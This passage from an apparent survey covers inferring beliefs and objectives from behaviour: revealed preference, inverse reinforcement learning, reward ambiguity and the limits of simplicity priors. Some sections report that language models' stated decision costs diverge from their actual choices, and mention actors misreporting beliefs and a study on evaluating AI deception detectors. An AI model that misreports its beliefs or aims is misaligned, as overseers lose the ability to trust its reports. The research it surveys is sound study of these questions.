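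Some theorists hold that choices can reveal beliefs only if the actor has some influence over which state of the world comes about. A government that pays for fortifications to deter an attack shows how much it wants to avoid one, which no bet on the attack would show. Baccelli argues that this influence is unnecessary, because some theories of choice other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem, but he thinks the problem is still just as embarrassing for those who want to rely on choices alone.

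Another solution is to collect a second ranking. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds lotteries whose prizes combine a state with a payoff, such as a 30% chance of "war and $100 million". If the actor's two rankings agree within each state, together they determine its probabilities over the relevant states. But because nobody can deliver such a prize, the observer would have to rely on what the actor says it would choose.

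### Can preference simply mean choice?

Some economists have tried to avoid the difficulty by defining preference as choice. On their view, an actor prefers A to B if it chooses A when it could have had B, so there is nothing further to infer. Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and still called the theory "completely untenable" in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024).

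The same preference leads to different choices under different beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will expect Sam to eat more of it. In games, a player's best move also depends on how the player ranks outcomes that only the opponent can choose between, and on which of them the player expects the opponent to choose. The player's own choices don't directly reveal that ranking.

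Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. On this view, Sam chose, and therefore preferred, a spoonful of something Sam took for avocado. In Beck's account of the proposal, the description must be consistent with what the agent believes about the options and include any perceived feature that would change the agent's choice. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" and holds that preference itself can remain a pattern in behaviour.

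Choices often become consistent only when they are described in fine detail. Suppose someone drinks coffee most mornings but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. The consistent ranking is over options like "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting", though the drinker has probably never thought in those terms. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) therefore recommends choosing whatever level of detail captures the choices, and only then asking which mental states explain them. These will usually be simpler, such as liking the taste of coffee.

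Beck objects to the second condition. The meeting presumably belongs in the description, and the colour of the cup does not, because the drinker cares about staying calm and does not care about cups. So to describe the options properly, the observer already needs the information about motives that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

Thoma concedes that an observer cannot describe a choice correctly without taking the actor's beliefs into account, which is the main point for anyone observing an unfamiliar actor. The rest of the dispute matters in practice when circumstances change. An observer who sees the coffee drinker only on quiet days will conclude that coffee always ranks above tea. That conclusion fits those days perfectly, but it will lead the observer to wrongly predict coffee on the first morning with a meeting.

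### Asking for the probabilities

An observer who obtains the actor's beliefs separately can use its decisions to work out how bad it considers each outcome. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with four language models from 2025. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the probability that a described patient had a certain condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The cases concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

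The researchers assumed that a model assigns separate losses to a false positive, a false negative and deferring. Suppose these are 1, 3 and 0.3. If the condition has probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 3p for ruling it out and 0.3 for deferring. A model that minimised its expected loss would rule the condition out when p was below 10%, diagnose it when p was above 70% and defer in between. If it could not defer, it would follow the mobilising government's rule and diagnose whenever p/(1 − p) was at least 1/3.

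Real decisions don't follow such a rule exactly, so Yamin and colleagues used a *logit* model, in which the probability of each decision is proportional to e raised to minus its expected cost. They then searched for the costs that made the observed decisions most probable. Multiplying all the costs and the amount of randomness by the same number doesn't change these probabilities, so the method recovers only ratios, such as how much worse a false negative is than a false positive.

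The researchers also asked the models directly what costs they would use, both for the task in general and for particular patients. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were optimal under each set of costs, given the probabilities. For the last two columns, the researchers put a probability into the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, by case | Fitted costs | Fitted, own probability supplied | Fitted, true probability supplied |
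|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |

The fitted costs explain 61–82% of the decisions, and the models' own reports explain 24–60%, so an observer who relied on the reports would have had a poor guide to what the models did. All four models described false negatives as worse, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied.

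The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they then used to count matches. Some models also deferred on almost every case in some settings. A deferral cost near zero easily matches that behaviour but reveals little about how the model weighs the two errors. This may be why the gap was widest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the reported costs matched none. There was hardly any gap for Llama. In four of the 16 combinations of model and condition, three of them involving Llama, at least one self-report matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the data, not the number of matches.

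### Supplying a probability changes the costs

Giving the two governments the same credible probability and seeing which stands down can tell them apart only if the new probability does not change their costs. When Yamin and colleagues put a probability into the decision prompt, the models deferred less, and the implied cost of deferring rose relative to the cost of a false positive. The implied costs changed even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate.

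The researchers checked this by predicting how much each model's decisions would improve if it had the true probabilities and kept its original costs. The predictions correlated at −0.26 with the real improvements, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller real ones. When the predictions also used the costs implied by the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75.

Instructions about costs had more predictable effects. Models told to use particular costs usually moved in the right direction, though they often fell short or went too far. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Predictions that assumed full obedience and unchanged beliefs correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements, and predictions from the costs the models actually adopted correlated at 0.91. The higher correlations in both experiments are partly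 a result of the method, because the researchers fitted the adopted costs to the same decisions they were predicting. Comparing 0.56 with −0.26 is fair, however, and suggests that an observer can change these models' costs without much disturbing their beliefs, but not the other way round.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that supplying a probability alters a model's effective preferences. Another explanation is that the models did not use their reported probabilities until they saw them in the prompt. The original fitted costs would then have compensated for the difference between the reported probability and whatever drove the decision, and the apparent change in costs would partly be a correction for that difference. The jump in consistency in the last two columns fits this explanation. The same group's earlier work counts against it, because it found that the models' reported probabilities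 agreed well with their decisions.

### Can the observer trust a reported belief?

In checks by Yamin and colleagues, random error in the reported probabilities had little effect on the typical cost ratio. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the same question changed it by less than 2%.

A consistent bias in an actor's reported beliefs would mislead the observer about what the actor wants, and neither check would detect it. Suppose an actor switches from waiting to acting when it privately thinks a threat is 10% likely, but always reports that belief as 20%. The observer would calculate the odds at the threshold as 1/4 instead of 1/9, and conclude that the actor minds a miss four times as much as a false alarm, when it actually minds a miss nine times as much. Strategic actors could misreport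 their beliefs on purpose, just as they can misstate their aims.

A stricter test is whether the patient's true condition helps predict the model's decision even after accounting for the reported probability. If it does, the model used information that it left out of its report. Yamin and colleagues found that reports from three of the four models did worse on this test when the question about probability also mentioned how serious errors would be. This wording also shifted the probabilities by 0.11 to 0.22 on a typical measure, compared with about 0.1 when they repeated the standard question. They therefore used the reports from the standard question.

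A language model's beliefs may also not carry over from one conversation to the next. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini maintained this under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when faced with strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so the researchers think the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself. In scenarios from MASK, an honesty benchmark, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. An observer who asks for a belief in one conversation and watches a decision in another, as Yamin and colleagues did, assumes that the belief was the same in both.

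According to Smith and colleagues, an observer who knows any two of an actor's beliefs, desires and actions can make a reasonable guess at the third. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, the observer knows only the actions and is unsure of both the beliefs and the desires.

Even the actions are weaker evidence than usual. People reveal their real beliefs when they act against their words, but a model in a chat produces only words. The medical decisions were also just text, and no patient's treatment depended on them. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents, which write code and use other software, may be easier to study because their actions can contradict their statements.

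### When the observer knows the goal

Bellot and colleagues assume away most of these difficulties. Their observer knows what the AI system is trying to maximise, that it always chooses the action it believes is best, and that it correctly predicts the effect of every available action in its present environment. The observer does not know what the system believes causes those effects.

Their medical AI system, which chooses between treatments A and B, shows why this matters. Suppose the system wants as many patients as possible to recover, but cannot tell apart five equally common types of patient. The table shows which treatments work for each type at first, and which would work once the second drug has given everyone healthy blood pressure, according to the two internal models the system might have.

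| Patient type | Blood pressure at first | Works at first | Works with the second drug, model 1 | Works with the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Healthy | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

At first, A works for two of the five types and B for three, so a system with either model prescribes B. With the second drug, a system with model 1 keeps prescribing B, while a system with model 2 switches to A. The two models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with healthy blood pressure, so nobody could tell from the earlier data, however much there was, which model the system has.

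The observer can still set limits on B's advantage. Types 1 and 4 had healthy blood pressure all along, so the second drug changes nothing for them. B beats A by one recovery in type 1 and ties in type 4. In each of the other three types, the difference could be anything from one recovery in A's favour to one in B's. B's average advantage over the five types therefore lies between (1 − 3)/5 and (1 + 3)/5, or −0.4 and 0.8. This is narrower than the range of −1 to 1 the observer would have with no data, but either treatment could still be the better one.

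Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An observer can rule out an action in the new setting exactly when some other action would be better under every internal model that fits the data. In the example, the observer could rule out A only if B's known lead among patients who already had healthy blood pressure, counted as a share of all patients, were larger than the share of patients whose blood pressure was poor. The lead is 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. If nine patients in ten had started with healthy blood pressure, the same lead would have been enough. An observer can therefore predict a system best in settings that resemble ones the system has often met.

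In practice, observers rarely know the goal for certain, so they can easily misread a switch of treatment. A system with model 2 would start prescribing A after the second drug arrived while still trying to cure as many patients as it could, but the hospital might suspect that the system no longer cared about recoveries.

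## Finding which objectives the behaviour cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an actor's reward function from its behaviour. In the idealised form of the problem, the observer already knows which situations the actor can be in, what the actor can do in each, where each action leads, how heavily the actor discounts the future and how it chooses. The observer has also watched long enough to know exactly how often the actor takes each action in each situation. Even with all this information, infinitely many reward functions usually fit the behaviour.

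Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could work out an optimal controller's cost function from its behaviour. Russell brought the question to machine learning in 1998 and noted that it has no unique answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of rewards that fit a given policy and proposed ways of choosing among them. They wanted to use this to learn skills by watching an expert and to find out what a natural system is maximising. Engineers care about the first use because reward functions are difficult to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that this is true even for a robot that has to put a peg in a hole using camera images.

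### Why a constant reward explains everything

A hypothetical armed group spends each season either in the hills or in a town, and can then stay or move. From the hills it always moves to the town, and once there it always stays. The group cares half as much about next season as about this one, so its discount factor is 0.5.

Assume for now that the reward depends only on where the group is. An action then matters only because of where it leads. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition: the behaviour is optimal exactly when, in every state, the chosen action leads on average to a future worth at least as much as any other action would. Write *h* for the reward of a season in the hills and *t* for a season in the town. Staying in the town for good is worth t + t/2 + t/4 and so on, or 2t. Starting in the hills and moving is worth h plus half of 2t,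 or h + t. The condition is therefore 2t ≥ h + t, which simplifies to

t ≥ h.

A reward of 1 for the town and 0 for the hills satisfies this, and so does 1,000 for the town and −1,000 for the hills. So does 3 for both, which would mean the group doesn't care where it is.

A constant reward fits any policy for the same reason that a constant utility function fits any purchases. If every action in every state has the reward *c*, every policy earns c / (1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. An observer who assumes that the actor is optimal can therefore never rule out that the actor is indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell called the problem of having so many solutions *degeneracy*. Banning constant rewards doesn't solve it, because every pair with *t* greater than *h* is still a solution.

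Indifference becomes testable if the observer expects some randomness in the actor's choices. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) notes that under the maximum-entropy model, a constant reward no longer fits every behaviour. An indifferent actor in that model picks its actions at random, so an indifferent group would leave the hills only half the time.

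### Three ways of picking one answer

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, an idea now known as *maximum margin*. In the example, moving to the town beats staying in the hills by (t − h)/2, and staying in the town beats leaving it by the same amount. The margins add up to t − h, which can grow without limit, so the observer has to cap the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method assigns 1 to the town and −1 to the hills. The method also penalises large rewards, and a heavy enough penalty reduces both values to 0. The observer has to choose the cap and the penalty, because neither can be inferred from the data. Nor is there evidence in the data that the group's preference is strong, since a group that barely preferred the town would behave in the same way.

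*Maximum entropy* methods, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, begin with summary statistics, such as the share of seasons the group spends in the town. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same share. The method selects the most random of them, because a more regular pattern would assume something the statistics don't show. In the simplest version, the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward. So the observer has decided which statistics matter and has assumed that mistakes become rarer, by a fixed formula, the more reward they lose.

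Ramachandran and Amir (2007) apply Bayes' rule to reward functions, so the observer starts with a prior and assigns a probability to each candidate reward instead of choosing one. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, their relative probability stays where the prior set it, however long the observer watches. The method still shows how widely the plausible rewards vary, provided that the observer reports the whole distribution and not just its average.

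More recent work, such as *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour and leaves the choice among them for later. For the group that never errs, that set is t ≥ h if reward depends only on the group's location. If its actions can also carry rewards, the set is larger and includes some very different motives.

### Potential shaping

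In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function that never changes which behaviour is optimal. The observer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from state *s* to state *s′*. This is *potential shaping*.

If the hills have a potential of 0 and the town has a potential of −4, then with a discount factor of 0.5 the group now loses 2 when it enters the town, gains 2 for each further season it stays there and gains 4 when it leaves. Staying in the hills is unaffected.

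Suppose the group starts in the hills, moves to the town and never leaves. It loses 2 at once and gains 2 in every later season. At the start, those gains are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2 and cancels the loss. If the group instead leaves after one season, it gains 4, which is worth 2 at the start and also cancels the loss. A group that starts in the town makes gains worth 4 at the start, whatever it does.

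This works for any potential, because the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the discounted Φ(s′) subtracted at the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Skalse and Abate describe the potential as a credit assigned to each state: the total reward of any policy that starts in *s* falls by Φ(s). Since all these policies lose the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

Shaping in effect moves reward through time. It can add a hardship now and an exactly matching compensation later, and the actor's behaviour in this setting will not show whether it experiences either.

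### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a noisily optimal actor. Their actor maximises its total reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, which is a number λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choice at each step. The larger λ is, the more random its behaviour. If V(s) is the value of being in state *s*, including future bonuses, the actor takes action *a* with probability

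π(a|s) = exp( ( f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) ) / λ ),

where f(s,a) is the reward and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the state that comes next. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

The observer knows everything on the right except *v*, the value function. Cao and colleagues prove that as long as the actor takes every action at least occasionally, any *v* produces a reward for which π is the noisily optimal policy and *v* is the correct value function. A wrong guess at *v* therefore never leads to a contradiction.

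A policy supplies too few numbers to determine the rewards behind it. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* unknowns, one for each state.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour when the armed group makes mistakes. Suppose the group now moves from the hills to the town with probability 0.8, and stays in the town with probability 0.8 once it is there. λ is 1 and the discount factor is still 0.5. If both states have a value of 0, the reward for each action is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and −1.61 for 0.2. If the hills have a value of 0 and the town has a value of 4, the reward for moving from the hills to the town is −0.22 − 0.5 × 4 + 0 = −2.22. The same method gives the other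 rewards.

| Motive | Value of hills, town | Hills: move | Hills: stay | Town: stay | Town: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Investment | 0, 4 | −2.22 | −1.61 | 1.78 | 2.39 |
| Place | 0, 2.77 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The names in the first column are interpretations. With the *duty* rewards, the group likes marching to the town and likes remaining there, but being in the town is worth no more to it than being in the hills. It might care about obeying a standing order to hold the town. With the *investment* rewards, the march is worse than a season's rest, and the group puts up with it for what comes afterwards. Once in the town, it would gain more this season by leaving, perhaps carrying off whatever it could, but it usually stays because it wants to be there next season too. These motives are very different, but both produce the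 same 80% in both places. The investment rewards are the duty rewards after potential shaping with −4 for the town, so the differences between the two rows are −2, 0, 2 and 4.

The *place* rewards again assume that the group cares only about where it is. Moving and staying must then have the same reward in each state, which is possible only if the town's value exceeds the hills' by 2.77. This assumption determines the rewards uniquely, apart from a constant added to all of them. Some behaviour would contradict the assumption. If the group stayed in the town 90% of the time but still left the hills 80% of the time, its behaviour in the town would imply a gap of 4.39 and its behaviour in the hills a gap of 2.77, so no reward that depended only on location would fit. Behaviour that fits the assumption doesn't prove it, since the duty and investment rewards fit the original behaviour equally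 well.

Many maximum-entropy algorithms make this choice implicitly. According to Cao and colleagues, they in effect treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the actor is myopic. In the example, this assumption selects duty. If an analyst ran such an algorithm and reported that the fighters like marching, that conclusion would come from the assumption built into the software.

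A simulation by Cao and colleagues had the same outcome on a larger scale. They generated a random reward function for ten states and five actions, computed the exact policy of a noisily optimal actor with a discount factor of 0.95, and searched for a reward that would reproduce it, starting from six random guesses. The search found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. More data would not have helped, because the search already used the full policy and the effects of every action, and these left ten of the reward's 50 values free.

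### What each behavioural model leaves open

How much remains ambiguous depends on how the observer thinks the actor chooses. Skalse and Abate classify the ambiguity for the three behavioural models that most IRL algorithms use. An *optimal* actor takes only the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* actor takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The third model is the *entropy-maximising* actor that Cao and colleagues studied.

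The two noisy actors differ in whether they plan for their own future mistakes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes, which is slightly faster unless the traveller misses a connection. An entropy-maximising traveller tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin, so may prefer the direct train. A Boltzmann-rational traveller also makes mistakes, but values each route as if they would make none later.

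| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What the observer can recover for the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | The best policies, but rarely the ranking of the rest |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping, and redistribution among an action's outcomes | The ranking of all policies |
| Entropy-maximising | The same as for Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies |

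The optimal actor's behaviour rules out the fewest objectives. An observer can assign its states any values, set the rewards of the best actions to match, make every other action worse by any amount, and still predict the same behaviour. If the armed group always marches to the town, staying in the hills might be slightly worse or catastrophic. The noisy group is more informative because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse they are. It marches four times as often as it stays, so marching must be better by log 4, or 1.39. If it stayed only one time in a hundred, the difference would be log 99, or about 4.6. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found something similar for people who judge which of two courses of events is better. Judgements with the right kind of random error leave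 less ambiguity than perfect ones, because the error rate shows how far apart the two options are in value. These inferences require the observer to be right about how mistakes arise, which is a large assumption.

Even the result for the optimal actor relies on the somewhat optimistic assumption that when several actions are equally good, the actor sometimes takes each of them. If the group has two equally good roads to the town and always uses the northern one, the observer can't tell whether the southern road is just as good or much worse.

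The table's other kind of change, redistribution, arises when the reward can depend on what an action leads to as well as on the action. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time and is worth 3 on average to each of two groups. The first group values success at 6 and failure at 0, while the second values success at 2 and failure at 4. The second group would rather lose, perhaps because it wants martyrs, but both groups attack equally often. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. Cao and colleagues' formula doesn't include it because they give each action in each state a single reward.

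In practice, observers see a record of what happened and not the policy, so they also learn little about situations the actor never enters. Rewards in states that the actor cannot reach could be anything. But Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in states an optimal actor could reach but avoids can't be high enough to make going there the better choice.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues compare how ambiguous the data leave the reward with how much ambiguity is acceptable for a given use. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that use, the observer can pick any of them.

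Predicting or reproducing behaviour in the same setting is a use of this kind, since the group will march 80% of the time whether its motive is duty or investment. With the noisy models, the observer can also work out which of any two policies the actor would prefer, as long as the setting and discount factor stay the same. With the optimal model, the observer can recover the best policy but usually not the second best, which is a problem if the best is unavailable.

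*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a way to learn from an expert whose exact objective remains unknown. The learner observes the expert at a task such as driving and assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which might include speed and distance from other cars. If the learner's driving has the same average amount of every feature as the expert's, both earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert, by the expert's own standards, without learning the weights. However, the method requires a complete list of the features the expert cares about.

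### When the ambiguity matters

If a flood cuts the road, a group setting out from the hills has to turn back and ends the season where it began. Both actions then lead to the hills, so only their immediate rewards affect the choice. With the duty rewards, the group still sets out 80% of the time. With the place rewards, it sets out half the time, since neither action is better. With the investment rewards, it sets out 35% of the time, because the march is a hardship and no longer brings any gain. Even after years of watching the group before the flood, the observer could not have known which of these rates to expect.

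A change in patience has the same effect. If the group stopped caring about next season altogether, the chance that it would march would again be 80%, 50% or 35%, depending on the motive. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does. Cao and colleagues cite it to explain why finding *some* reward that fits the behaviour is often not enough.

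The flood example also assumes that the hardship lies in setting out. If it lies in fighting through the town gate instead, a group that turns back at the water avoids the hardship. Every march before the flood reached the town, so the observer cannot tell where along the way the hardship occurs.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which two reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment and opposite behaviour in another. A simulated agent moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right and −1 for landing anywhere to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right but 2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal, and the reverse on the left. Trying to go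 right on the slippery grid earns 1 on average under both, so the agent behaves identically. On a dry grid, where it always lands where it aims, the agent goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action's effects differ, even slightly, between the old setting and the new one. Then for any average value we choose, there is a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new setting. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome, so it doesn't apply to an observer who has good reason to assume that rewards depend only on actions.

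Even without that freedom, two reward functions that lead to the same choice under one discount factor can lead to different choices under another. Suppose an actor can go straight to its destination or stop on the way, and we add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for the step after it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the subtraction is worth exactly 90 at the start, so the two changes cancel and don't affect the actor's choice. With a discount factor of 0.8, the subtraction is worth only 80, so stopping becomes more attractive by 10. Scaling up both changes would increase this effect, so even a slight change in the discount factor could reverse the choice.

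These results describe the worst case, and many of the rival rewards are contrived, like the armed group's secret loan. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who expects the true reward to be simple and so looks only for simple ones. This can make the inference work, but only if the simple rewards that fit the behaviour also agree about the new setting. Duty, investment and place are all fairly simple, so looking for simple rewards may not help the observer choose between them. The observer can often do better by watching the actor in a different setting. In a simulation by Cao and colleagues, adding the policy of an actor with the same rewards but a different discount factor was enough to recover the true reward, up to a constant.

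## Choosing an assumption about how rational the actor is

Even the most encouraging of these results assume that the observer knows how the actor chooses. With a real actor, the observer has to guess this too, and a different guess can reverse the inferred objective. Suppose a chess player keeps losing. He may be a weak player who wants to win, or a strong one who wants to lose because he has bet against himself. An observer who sees only the results can't tell what he wants without first assuming how well he plays.

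### Every objective fits every behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who has to infer an actor's objective and its rationality together. They call the link between the two a *planner*: a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the actor's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with an observed policy π if

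p(R) = π.

In this setting, the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so it can predict every move the chess player will make. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into decisions) produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward function it is given. So the player might want to win, to lose or to arrange his pawns in a pleasing pattern, and some planner would produce exactly his moves from each of these aims. Watching more games can't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the player would do in every position. But if the planner is known, watching the actor in new settings often narrows down the possible reward functions.

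A helper in this position can't limit the harm it might do. Mindermann and Armstrong measure harm by *regret*, the gap between what the best policy would earn and what the helper's policy earns. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that every policy the helper could follow has, under some reward function, a regret of at least half the maximum possible.

### Why simplicity may not help

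When several explanations fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this rule doesn't favour the combination of aim and level of rationality that people find sensible, such as a wish to win and a limited ability to look ahead. They construct four rival combinations.

| Reward | Planner | What it implies about the chess player |
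|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | He wants nothing and moves by habit |
| 1 for the move he makes in each position, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | He wants to make exactly these moves and never errs |
| −1 for the move he makes in each position, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | He hates these moves and always picks what he hates most |
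| The opposite of the sensible reward | Reverses the reward, then decides as the sensible planner would | He wants to lose but plans as if he wanted to win |

They call the pairs in the top three rows *degenerate*. The player in the bottom row differs from the strong player who has bet against himself. A strong player trying to lose would turn down a free rook, and a weak player trying to win would take it, so you could soon tell them apart from their moves. But you could never tell the weak player who wants to win from the player in the bottom row this way, because they make the same move in every position. Asking the player what he wants doesn't settle it either, because his answer is also behaviour, and each planner can be extended to produce it.

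Mindermann and Armstrong compare the pairs by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A program that contains a compatible pair needs only a short extra instruction to compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A program that contains the policy can build any of the degenerate pairs with another short instruction, so the degenerate pairs are within a small number of bits, *c*, of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a short instruction, so any pair and its opposite differ in complexity by at most *c*.

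These steps have been proved for programming languages that can express such instructions briefly. Ordinary languages can, but someone could invent one in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to write.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, human bias is intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to specify the size of this effect for every product. Second, people disagree about which choices are rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions, so any particular account includes decisions that the behaviour doesn't settle. Third,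 thinkers have long looked for a simple rule for separating aims from errors and haven't found one.

### Would the argument also defeat physics?

One critic replied that the same reasoning would stop physicists from finding the laws of nature. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. A degenerate alternative would pair an empty void as the initial condition with a single law that lists everything that has happened since. This pair is also only slightly more complex than the history itself, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

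The critic also noted that the sensible pair may be complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the chess player's policy has 10,000 bits and works by combining a wish to win with a limited ability to look ahead. The sensible pair then takes about 10,000 bits, while a degenerate pair takes a few more because it has to contain the whole policy. A search for the simplest pair would therefore find the sensible one first. This is quite plausible for chess, since "wants to win and looks two moves ahead" is far shorter than a list of moves for every position, but it is much less clear whether it holds for a whole human being.

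Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, including the results of future experiments. The equivalent for a person is finding that person's policy. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, but an observer who could predict everything a person did would still have to separate the person's aims from their errors. The critic replied that physicists want laws not only to predict events but also to know what would have happened under different conditions.

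Armstrong's other answer is that the sensible pair contains more information than the degenerate pairs. It gives the policy and also shows how far each choice falls short of the actor's aims. In the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial, because the actor either never errs or always errs as badly as possible. The sensible pair must therefore be longer, unless some short program can extract the extra information from the policy. The critic thought this argument assumed its conclusion. Armstrong accepted that such a program might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that it doesn't.

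The opposite pair is harder to dismiss than the degenerate ones, but the theorem about it shows only that its length differs from the sensible pair's by at most *c* bits. The theorem doesn't establish which pair is shorter, so simplicity could still favour the right one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if reversing the signs took ten bits, the sensible pair would be 1,024 times as probable as its opposite. Relying on this would be unwise, though, because a different and equally reasonable programming language could reverse a gap of ten bits.

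People rarely notice the problem because they have a built-in theory of mind, a capacity for working out what others think and want. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that this capacity makes the same split between objectives and rationality seem natural to most humans. He compares it to explaining lightning by the anger of Thor. An angry god is an easy idea for someone with human instincts, but a full description of one is far more complex than electromagnetism. An AI system without those instincts could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational without being wrong about any fact.

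An objector in the same exchange finds this too strong. The objector argues that people do prefer a happy life to one of agony, and that having several mathematical descriptions of that preference doesn't make it a matter of interpretation. We could also measure temperature on a scale that gives hotter things lower numbers, but some things would still be hotter than others. This is a fair point against treating preferences as nothing more than a stance, but it doesn't help an observer who has only the policy. That observer may need other kinds of facts, such as how the actor's brain or program produces its choices.

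The theorems therefore establish that, without any assumption about the planner, behaviour puts no limit on what the objective could be. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but don't prove, that simplicity can't supply the missing assumption. They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observers can't learn these from observation alone.

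### Assuming that mistakes are random

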